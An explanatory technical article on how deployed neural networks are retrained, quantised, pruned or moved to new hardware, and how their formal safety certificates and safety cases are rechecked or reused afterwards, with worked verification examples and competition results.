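# Changing neural networks after deployment, and rechecking their safety after each change

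## Why deployed networks are changed, and what a safety certificate covers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by to compute an output. A training procedure adjusts these weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks sort mammograms, block malicious files, control machines and write text. Where a wrong output can do harm, developers test a network before putting it into service, and for some networks they can also prove that a stated safety property holds.

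Many networks change after deployment. Operators retrain them when the incoming data drift, compress them to reduce the computing power they need, and move them to new chips and software. Each step produces a system that differs, if only slightly, from the one that was tested or formally verified. A safety case is the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Retraining may invalidate it, according to Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, because developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the model. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed and what the evidence covered.

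### How the data shift

Training relies on the assumption that the data a network receives in use will resemble its training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) factors in two ways, as P(x)·P(y|x) and as P(y)·P(x|y). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the usual names for shifts, which depend on which factor changed. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the label for a given input stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels, P(y), change, but the distribution of inputs within each label, P(x|y), stays the same. In concept shift, the relation P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct label.

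*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Researchers have measured the effect of such differences in medical imaging. For *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues ran one commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, taken on machines from three manufacturers. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated scores of 23 or more as suspicious. At that threshold, it flagged 90.5% of the cancers on both Siemens and GE images, but 65.7% on Philips images. According to the vendor, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, with a confidence interval from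 48% to 81%. The study compared machines side by side rather than following one clinic over time, but a clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one would experience the difference as a covariate shift.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) did find a shift over time. The team set the threshold of Google's mammography network on British screening data from 2016, then ran the network silently alongside human readers at two London services in 2023. It would have called back 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further examination, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team moved the threshold, and the network's rates in the following weeks were 6.7% and 10%. The network still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as before, so the problem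 was mostly the threshold.

Label shift can make a detector much less useful even when the images in each class look the same as before. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which eleven teams built networks to find early neoplasia, abnormal growth that can become cancer, in images of the gullet. The organisers set each network's threshold so that it caught 90% of the neoplasia, then measured the share of its alarms that were correct. On the full test set, where about 12% of the images showed neoplasia, 32% of the best network's alarms were correct. When the organisers resampled the same images to the ratio they expect in routine surveillance, one image with neoplasia to a hundred without, the median share of correct alarms fell to 3.5%.

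The drop follows from arithmetic alone. The network must raise a false alarm on about 27 of every 100 normal images for 32% of its alarms to be correct at the first ratio. At a ratio of one to a hundred, there are only 0.9 true alarms for those 27 false ones, so about 3% of alarms are correct.

Malware detection is the standard example of concept shift because an opponent causes the shift. A detector learns which features of a file are associated with malware. *Trident* (2026) notes that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and modify the code until nothing flags it. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) measures the result by identifying features that significantly indicate one class in the training data and checking whether they still indicate that class in each later batch. If they don't, the detector is relying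 on outdated associations.

A real change can fall into more than one of the three categories. Evolving malware can change both the mix of inputs and their relation to the label, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out. In medicine, a revised treatment protocol changes which outcome follows from given patient features. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that if the patient mix changes at the same time, a remedy designed for only one of these changes will not be enough. Missing labels also make diagnosis hard. Measuring safety again under covariate shift requires new data with correct labels, and Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) observe in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* that operators often cannot get those labels while the system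 is running.

### What operators change, and why

Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on new data, directly addresses drift. In malware detection, for example, experts routinely label a selection of new files, add them to the training set and retrain the classifier. Picardi and colleagues say that developers may also fine-tune because operation has produced data that could improve the model, or because an assumption in the safety case has turned out to be false. Their example of a false assumption is a speech recogniser whose safety case assumes adult voices, but which children start to use. Developers also fine-tune a network to correct its errors on particular inputs.

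Fine-tuning needs labels, or at least a curated set of examples, and both take time to prepare. Test-time adaptation needs neither, because it updates the network's weights during use, based on the unlabelled inputs the network receives.

Other changes have nothing to do with drift. A large network costs memory, electricity and time at every use, and quantisation cuts all of these by storing each weight in fewer bits. The simplest scheme picks a step size s and replaces each weight w by the nearest multiple of s:

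q = s · round(w/s)

Rounding changes w/s by at most 1/2, so the stored weight q differs from w by at most s/2, as long as w is within the range the format can express. If the largest weight has size W and the format has b bits, a common choice is s = W/(2^(b−1) − 1). With W = 1, eight bits give a step s of about 0.008 and an error of at most 0.004 per weight, while four bits give a step of about 0.14 and an error of up to 0.07. A network adds up many products of weights and inputs, so these errors accumulate or cancel. In a single sum Σ w_i·x_i, the total error is at most (s/2)·Σ|x_i|, a bound that grows with the number of inputs.

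Pruning also saves resources, by setting some weights to zero so that the chip doesn't have to store them or multiply by them. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) groups pruning with quantisation as an approximation, because both change the weights slightly and the new network does the same job as the old one. Operators may also move a network to another chip or runtime (the software that executes the network) because the new hardware is cheaper or faster, or because a supplier has updated the software. The move doesn't change the weights, but the numerical results can still differ in their last digits.

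*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives rough figures for how common some of these changes are among openly published models, based on downloads from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Fine-tuned versions of other models accounted for 21% of downloads, versions with further large-scale pretraining for 16% and quantised versions for 4%. Models that had gone through two or more rounds of modification made up 7%. Downloads are a loose proxy for use, and the count misses anyone who quantises a model after downloading it, so the 4% figure probably understates how common quantisation is before deployment.

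### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proof, or a guarantee with a stated error probability, that a given network has a given property. The certified statement is that, for every input x in a region X, the network with weights w, computed in arithmetic A, gives an output that satisfies the property ψ. Changing X, w, A or ψ produces a different statement, which may be false.

ACAS Xu, a standard test problem, shows how specific the statement is. It consists of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs for the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each advisory. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, count 186 verification tasks, because four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to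 one network each. A proof that one network has a property does not show that the other 44 have it, even though they all share an architecture and do closely related jobs.

People often don't record which arithmetic a proof assumes. A proof typically treats the weights and inputs as real numbers, while the deployed network computes with a limited number of digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this difference and misled every verifier they tested. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, redesigned the language in which engineers state properties for verification, partly because version 1.0 gave users no way to specify which number type a proof should assume. They add that the record should also include the version of the file format, which current practice sometimes omits, because the meaning of a network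 file can change between versions.

The input region can be small or very large. Local robustness, the most studied property, requires that every input within a stated distance of a given input gets the same label, so the region is a small box around one image. In control problems, the region can be every state the machine may occupy. The property is the condition the output must meet for every input in the region, for example that one class scores highest or that a predicted value stays between two limits.

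The table shows which parts each event disturbs.

| Event | Weights | Arithmetic | Input region | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift alone | same | same | same, but arriving inputs may lie outside it | same, but perhaps no longer the right one |
| Fine-tuning | new | same | same | same, unless the task changes |
| Test-time adaptation | new after every update | same | same | same |
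| Quantisation | new | new if the chip also computes in fewer bits | same | same |
| Pruning | new | same | same | same |
| New chip or runtime | same | new | same | same |

Distribution shift differs from the other rows because it doesn't change the network. A certificate that was true before the shift is still true afterwards, but it may not cover the new inputs. Suppose a hospital holds local robustness certificates for a thousand mammograms from its old machine. Images from the new machine may lie outside all thousand boxes of inputs that the certificates cover, in which case the certificates don't apply to new patients.

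For one network that classifies small photographs, Ladner and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proved that changing any combination of pixels by up to 2/255 of the brightness range cannot alter the label. Each proof holds permanently for that network and image, but the share is an ordinary test-set statistic and could be quite different on images from another source.

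The same competition includes certificates for simple control tasks in which the region is the entire bounded state space, so inputs stay inside it however they shift within those bounds. These certificates are less exposed to changes in the inputs, but they also depend on a model, included in the verified file, of how the controlled machine moves. If the machine wears or its load changes, the model no longer matches it, and the proof doesn't cover the machine's new behavior.

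Concept shift is subtler because a proof can remain valid after the label it guarantees has become wrong. For example, a malware detector might be proved to label every file in some region "harmless" at a time when files of that kind really are harmless. If attackers later learn to hide malicious code in such files, the proof still holds, but it now guarantees that the detector will label those malicious files "harmless".

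### A certificate lost to rounding

A network small enough to work through by hand shows what happens when the weights change and the region and the property do not. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and chooses between two classes. Its margin, the score of the chosen class minus the score of its rival, is

f(x) = 2.7·x1 − 1.8·x2 − 0.4

The given input is (1, 1), where the margin is 0.5. The property is that the label stays the same, meaning f stays positive, when each input varies anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Because f is linear, its lowest value over that square is at a corner. The weight on x1 is positive and the weight on x2 is negative, so f is lowest where x1 is smallest and x2 is largest. At that corner, (0.9, 1.1), the margin is 2.43 − 1.98 − 0.4 = 0.05, which is above zero, so the label is certified for the whole square.

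Now round the two weights to the nearest 0.5 and leave the constant alone. The formula gives 0.5·round(5.4) = 2.5 and 0.5·round(−3.6) = −2.0. Each weight has moved by 0.2, within the permitted error of 0.25. The new margin is

g(x) = 2.5·x1 − 2.0·x2 − 0.4

| Input | Margin before rounding | Margin after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 1.1) | 0.05 | −0.35 |

After rounding, the network still gives the same answer at (1, 1), so a test on that input would pass. But the label flips at the corner, so the certificate no longer holds. Rounding reduced the margin by 0.4 at both points, and the margin had been 0.5 at (1, 1) but only 0.05 at the corner. g is now negative on about 31% of the square, so the failure extends well beyond the corner.

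A finer grid would have been safe. With step s, each weight moves by at most s/2 and each input is at most 1.1, so the margin falls by at most 1.1·s. Any step below 0.045 therefore keeps the margin positive throughout. Some larger steps are also safe, such as 0.3, which leaves the weights 2.7 and 1.8 unchanged because both are multiples of 0.3.

### Proofs, guarantees and tests

The example also shows the difference between a proof and a test, which people tend to confuse. The corner calculation is a proof that covers all the infinitely many points of the square, while running the network at (1, 1) is a test that covers one point. Measuring test-set accuracy is a larger test, since, as Ugare and colleagues note, it checks performance on a finite number of inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the same distinction between a certificate and a test-set score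 when it recommends verification for classifiers that an adversary will probe.

With two inputs, more testing would have been enough, because ten random points in the square have about a 97% chance of including at least one in the failing 31%. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and the failing part of a region can then be so small that random sampling practically never lands in it. Directed search does better than sampling, but it can miss it too. Ladner and colleagues include a set of tasks with counterexamples placed where the usual gradient-guided search is unlikely to find them.

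A statistical guarantee is stronger than a test but weaker than a proof. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs from some distribution, the chance that n inputs drawn at random from it produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, that chance is just under 5%, so 3,000 random inputs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Two of the tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, offer a more refined statistical guarantee through conformal prediction, which uses sampled inputs to compute a bound that holds for a new input from the same distribution with at least a stated probability. This method can handle larger networks and inputs than NNV's exact methods can.

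A proof holds for every input in the region, however often each one occurs. A statistical guarantee also assumes a particular distribution of inputs over the region, so it can fail if rare bad inputs become common, even when the network is unchanged and every new input lies inside the region.

### Sound and complete verifiers

Real networks are too large for engineers to do the corner calculation by hand, so they use a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a property. A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it can decide every property given enough time. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a cautious estimate of the output range and return "unknown" when the estimate is too loose to decide the property.

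This can happen in the small network if it computes the scores of its two classes separately, as A = 3.0·x1 − 0.8·x2 and B = 0.3·x1 + 1.0·x2 + 0.4. Their difference A − B equals the original margin f, whose true minimum is 0.05. A quick verifier bounds each score by itself. The lowest possible A is 1.82 and the highest possible B is 1.83, so the best margin it can guarantee is −0.01, and it returns "unknown" for a property that is true. The estimate is loose because the lowest A and the highest B require different values of x1 (0.9 and 1.1), so they cannot occur together.

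Cutting the square in two at x1 = 1.0 removes the difficulty. In the left half, A is at least 1.82 and B is at most 1.80, so the margin is at least 0.02. In the right half, A is at least 2.12 and B is at most 1.83. The property therefore holds in both halves, and so on the whole square. This method, called branch and bound, splits the problem into cases until a bound settles each one. Complete verifiers are usually based on it. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so much of the field gives up completeness for speed.

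Giving up soundness is more serious, but at least one tool does so openly. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, searches for the extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found are acceptable. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, which makes them closer to a thorough test than to a proof.

Soundness is also a claim about a method on paper, and the program that implements the method can have bugs. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong verdict and award 10 for a right one, but wrong verdicts still occur. On the 3,373 tasks of the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave 3,164 correct answers and one that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such failures. A newcomer called Agate had 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor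 showing to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Anyone can check a verdict that a property fails by running the network on the input the verifier supplies, but a verdict that the property holds is harder to check because there is usually nothing to run. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to supply a proof with each verdict that a property holds.

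## Checking every changed model from scratch

The strictest policy treats a changed network as a new network that nobody has checked yet. The case for it rests on what a verifier actually proves. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the statement as

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The precondition P defines the input region, and the postcondition Q is the property that the output of the network f must satisfy. In one of the ACAS Xu properties, P describes an intruder directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, and Q rules out the advisory "clear of conflict". Fine-tuning or quantisation replaces f with a different function g. The old proof is only about f, so applying it to g requires a further argument that connects the two functions.

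In practice g is usually close to f. Quantisation is a good way to test whether a small change has a small, or at least predictable, effect, because a single number, the bit width, sets the size of the change.

### Robustness at different bit widths

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that a network can lose robustness when it is quantized with more bits, so a successful check at a low bit width doesn't settle the higher ones. This happens because of rounding. For example, 5/16 (0.3125) becomes 0.5 when rounded to the nearest half, 0.25 when rounded to the nearest quarter, and 0.375 when rounded to the nearest eighth (a tie, rounded up). If a network's decision depends on whether this value exceeds 0.3, the versions that round to halves and eighths agree with the original network, but the version that rounds to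 quarters does not. The team built a seven-neuron network that behaves this way. Around one input it is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two, and around another input it is robust only with two.

They then looked for the effect in a trained network, an 890-neuron classifier of handwritten digits. For each bit width from 6 to 10, they checked whether changing every pixel by up to one or two grey levels could alter the label, and compared the result with that for the unrounded network. The table covers the 244 images for which every check finished in time.

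| Bits | Correct labels | Robust | Robust before rounding only | Robust after rounding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The share of robust images never fell as bits were added, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10. A check at one width therefore gives a fair idea of the overall share at a nearby width, but it doesn't show whether a particular image is robust there. Most of the 25% at 6 bits were probably plain errors that an ordinary test would have caught, since accuracy had also dropped by about 21 points. At 9 and 10 bits, the disagreement is one image in each direction.

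*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports similar behaviour in networks trained on two small datasets, where the verdicts on some properties change erratically from one bit width to the next. The paper suggests that these properties were already close to failing. If that is right, properties that hold by a comfortable margin should still hold after most rounding, but identifying them requires computing the margins.

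Giacobbe and colleagues also found a change after quantisation that an accuracy test would not have revealed. They trained a network to predict students' maths scores out of 100, then computed the largest possible gap between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender. The gap was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6.

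### How branch and bound proves a property

In a network of ReLU neurons, a verifier using branch and bound can split the neurons instead of the input region. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on h = max(z, 0). When z is positive, the neuron is active and h = z. When z is negative, it is inactive and h = 0. In either state the neuron is linear, which makes it easy to find the extremes. The difficulty comes from neurons that can be in either state, depending on the input.

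Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that each vary between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons, with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and its margin is

f = 2.5 − h1 − h2

The property is that f stays positive over the whole square.

The verifier starts by relaxing the neurons. Both z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2, so either neuron may be active or inactive. The verifier replaces the bent graph of h = max(z, 0) with the triangle that encloses it, where h is at least 0, at least z, and at most z/2 + 1. The triangle includes some combinations of z and h that the real neuron never produces, but its constraints are all linear.

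Next, it adds the two upper limits to get h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2. The right side equals x1 + 2, which is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.5. This bound isn't enough to prove the property. The margin may actually be negative for some input, or the bound may be negative only because the relaxation is loose.

The verifier then splits the first neuron into its two cases and bounds the margin again in each. If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 is exactly 0 and h2 is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which proves this case. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 is exactly x1 + x2, but the relaxation of h2 still gives a lower bound of −0.5. The verifier therefore splits the second neuron within that case and proves both halves.

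| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 | undecided |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | undecided |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | proved |

The three proved cases cover the whole square, so the property holds. If the verifier had needed to split every neuron in every case, it would have ended with four cases, and a network with n such neurons could need 2^n. Good bounds settle many cases before every neuron has been split, and neurons that keep the same state over the whole region need no split.

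Suppose an update raises the weight on h1 from 1 to 1.3. At the corner (1, 1), where h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, the margin falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so the property is now false. The proof for the case z1 ≤ 0 still holds, because h1 is 0 there and its weight has no effect, but a verifier that starts from scratch repeats that proof too. Methods that reuse an earlier proof try to avoid this repetition.

The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bounds from the same family but adds branch and bound, and it proved 1,982. The comparison is not entirely fair, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

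### The worst case in theory

Katz and colleagues (2017) showed that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, according to Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves every instance of one in polynomial time.

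3-SAT is the logic puzzle of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a given formula. The proof of hardness turns this puzzle into a network, and one benchmark in the 2026 competition does the same. Each input stands for a variable and ranges from 0 to 1, half of the network computes the formula, and the other half excludes inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample to the network's property is then a solution to the puzzle. Four verifiers solved all 100 of these problems, which have up to 100 variables. NP-completeness means that no known method is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify.

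For quantised networks, Henzinger and colleagues proved the stronger result that verification is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Two features of the proof limit its practical relevance. It allows properties that apply logical operations to whole strings of output bits, which the team notes is more than the usual properties need. It also uses numbers whose width grows exponentially with the size of the problem being encoded. On a chip with a fixed width of 8 bits, a counterexample is a short list of 8-bit numbers that anyone can check by running the network, so the search for one remains within NP.

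In practice, quantised networks are harder to verify because rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. This makes methods that rely on the two straight pieces very inefficient. Giacobbe and colleagues instead translated the network's exact integer arithmetic into logical formulas for a general-purpose solver. The median check of their 890-neuron classifier took 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits.

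Better encodings have greatly reduced these times. Henzinger and colleagues simplified the formulas for a 6-bit network of the same shape and, with the same underlying solver, cut the median time of the checks that finished by a factor of about 560. But when they allowed each pixel to change by four grey levels, they could decide only 56% of the images. Bit width also affects verification time less regularly than the 2020 times suggest. *QNNVerifier* (2021) found that verification time rose with bit width only below 16 bits, and only for some properties.

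### What verifiers could handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the main track's problems overall, by proof or by counterexample, but the share varied a lot between types of network.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Problems | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 100% |
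| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 61.5% |
| Road-sign classifiers, mostly 1-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its properties are easier to check because they allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers are hard because they combine more kinds of nonlinear operation than ordinary ReLU networks. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed this benchmark, had already made its two transformers unusually shallow and narrow. Another tool, ACT, reportedly produced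 proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result should be treated with caution because the benchmark leaves out most problems with known counterexamples, so it can't reliably expose a verifier that approves false properties.

The road-sign networks are an extreme case of quantisation. Their 80% consists entirely of counterexamples, and no verifier proved any property of these networks.

The percentages also depend on which problems the proposers of each benchmark selected. For CIFAR-100, for instance, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a quick method could verify. Six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify give a better estimate of how long a full recheck takes. Ladner and colleagues describe a run of α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 checks timed out, including 14% of those for the worst network.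 If a machine handles one image at a time, the timed-out checks alone would take 37 hours for the easiest network and 398 hours for the hardest. An operator who retrains every month would have to repeat the checks every month, although they are independent and can run on many machines at once.

Verification can take more work even when an update leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which more neurons can switch between active and inactive, which gives the verifier more cases to check. So the time an earlier check took doesn't reliably predict how long the next one will take.

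### Automating the recheck and limiting its scope

Defenders of full rechecks can answer that much of this work can be automated. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the standard format keeps the property and the network in separate files. After an update, the operator can swap in the new network file and check the same list of properties overnight. Verifiers are also becoming easier to obtain. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams, while the 2026 competition had thirteen tools. Two researchers built one of these, Vibecheck, using an AI coding assistant for two months. It came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong verdicts.

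The list of properties may also need revision. For image classifiers, people usually approximate the set of realistic inputs with small regions around the training images. If an operator fine-tunes a network because its inputs have drifted, the old regions still describe the old inputs. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a way to cover more of the input space by clustering images that share a label and verifying a larger region around the centre of each cluster. They suggest that a deployed system could use these regions as a run-time guard and trust the network only inside them. After an update, the new network would be unverified in those regions, so the operator would have to recompute the guard as well.

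A safety case contains many claims besides formal properties, and here a recheck can be narrower. Picardi and colleagues start from AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. It has six stages, which cover the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Current practice, they write, is to repeat the whole process after any retraining. They propose to trace the change instead:

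1. While building the original safety case, developers identify the assumptions it depends on and set up monitors for them.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, experts work out which claims the change affects and record their reasoning in an impact report.
3. The team chooses a response, which may be retraining or simply a restriction on where the system operates.
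4. After retraining, the team repeats only the affected parts of AMLAS and updates both the safety case and the monitors.

One of their examples shows why each claim has to be traced separately. An object classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and the system meets the object about once in 10 hours of operation, so it misclassifies the object about once in 77 hours. If the object becomes twice as common, the error rate doubles to about once in 38 hours, even though the network and its measured accuracy have not changed. If the network is retrained instead, the evidence for the encounter rate still stands, but the accuracy has to be measured again because the old figure belongs to the old network.

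How much checking developers can skip after retraining depends on the type of claim. Evidence that people labelled the old data correctly is still valid, and so are the hazard analysis and the safety requirements, unless the task has changed. Claims about the network's outputs generally have to be checked again. Picardi and colleagues hope that developers can skip some assurance work for "frozen" layers, which retraining leaves unchanged. But if any later layer changes, the output can change for every input, so developers have to redo a proof about the output even when most of the weights are the same.

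Engineers can skip more of the verification when a system consists of separate networks. After retraining one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, they have to repeat at most 10 of the 186 verification tasks, provided that the other 44 networks are unchanged.

The York proposal is still a plan. Its impact assessment is expected to rely on human judgement rather than automation, and it has no strategy yet for assuring a model that developers retrain in increments. If an expert wrongly decides that a change doesn't affect a claim, later steps may miss the error. Rechecking every formal property avoids that risk, and for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, it takes so little time that there is hardly a reason not to do it.

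### Language models

No such proof covers the general behaviour of a large language model. These models have billions of parameters and use the transformer architecture, which verifiers had difficulty with even in networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. A verifier also needs the postcondition Q as a formula over the network's outputs, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

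The sentence classifiers in the competition illustrate the current limits of proofs about text. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the sentences into two classes. The competition uses two such classifiers, one of which is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The verifier has to prove that every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the right class. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier, so they remain true if the operator updates Sentence-BERT, but the updated model may place the same sentences outside the boxes.

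For a language model, a full recheck means repeating tests on the new version. Developers can measure its refusal rate again (the share of harmful requests it declines) and rerun the attacks they tried on the old version. This takes much less computation than a proof and is just as easy to automate, but the results apply only to the prompts in the test and, if the testers sampled them at random, to other prompts from the same source.

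## Reusing the proof made for the old model

A full recheck discards everything the verifier computed for the old network, even though much of that work is likely to give the same results after a small update. Ugare and colleagues argue that a network and its updated version behave similarly on most inputs, so their proofs should also be similar, and the verifier can use the first proof to produce the second faster. The operator still gets a proof about the new network.

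An earlier paper, *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, raised the same idea for self-driving cars, whose engineers improve the perception network gradually. It examines how to transfer an old safety result when the car meets new kinds of input or the engineers fine-tune the network. Verifiers for ordinary software also reuse old proofs, but a typical software edit changes only a small part of a large program. A network update usually changes weights in many layers at once, so a verifier can rarely skip rechecking a part because it is unchanged.

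### A stored tree of cases

In 2023 Ugare and colleagues released IVAN, which works with any verifier based on branch and bound, a method that splits a problem into cases until a bound settles each one. While the verifier checks the old network, IVAN records the splits as a tree whose root is the whole problem. Each split adds two branches, one where a neuron is active and one where it is inactive. In a finished proof, the leaves are the cases that the verifier proved.

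The two-neuron network from the previous section, with the margin 2.5 − h1 − h2, has a small tree of this kind. Two of the verifier's five bounds failed to prove the property, and the other three belong to the leaves. Suppose an update raises the weight on h1 from 1 to 1.1. A verifier that starts from scratch gets a bound of −0.7 on the whole problem and −0.7 again when the first neuron is active, before reaching the three cases it can prove. A verifier that starts from the stored leaves computes only the bounds for those three cases, which are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3.

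A tree with two branches at every split has exactly one more leaf than it has splits. Plain reuse of the leaves can therefore save almost half of the bounding steps, but no more than that if the new network needs the same tree. To save more, IVAN has to make the tree smaller, which means finding the splits that contributed little to the old proof. It gives each split an improvement score:

I(n, r) = min(LB(n₁) − LB(n), LB(n₂) − LB(n))

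Here n is a case, r is the neuron the verifier split to divide it, and n₁ and n₂ are the two resulting cases. LB is the lower bound the verifier computed for a case's margin on the old network. The score uses the smaller of the two improvements because the verifier has to prove both cases, and a split that helps only one leaves the other as hard as before.

IVAN removes a split if its score is below a threshold θ. Only one of the split's two subtrees can take its place, so IVAN keeps the subtree of the case whose bound rose less, on the reasoning that this case more closely resembles the problem without the split. The verifier then starts on the new network from the leaves of the pruned tree.

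If a leaf needs further splitting, the old scores also influence which neuron comes next. For each neuron, IVAN averages the improvement scores over all the places where the verifier split it, which gives H_obs, and combines the average with the verifier's usual estimate H:

H_new = α·H + (1 − α)·(H_obs − θ)

With α = 1 the verifier does not use the old proof when it chooses a neuron, and with α = 0 it uses only the old scores. When this reordering was tested by itself on a small classifier, α = 0.25 with θ = 0.01 worked best. With θ = 0 the reordering saved no time, so most of its benefit came from avoiding splits that had worked badly.

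### From nine bounding steps to three

Ugare and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLU neurons, r1 to r4. The property is that the output stays at or above −14, so the verifier must show that the output plus 14 is at least 0. On the old network, its first lower bound on that sum is −7, which is too low. It then splits r1 and keeps splitting, making four splits and computing nine bounds in total. The updated network needs the same tree of splits, so verifying it from scratch would take the same amount of work.

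| Method on the updated network | Bounding steps | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Start from the old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| Start from scratch, with neurons reordered by score | 5 | 2 |
| Remove the poor split, then start from the remaining leaves | 3 | 0 |

The poor split is the first one, on r1. When IVAN removes it, it also removes one of the two subtrees below it, along with two leaves. The tree now has three leaves, and the verifier proves all of them on the updated network without another split.

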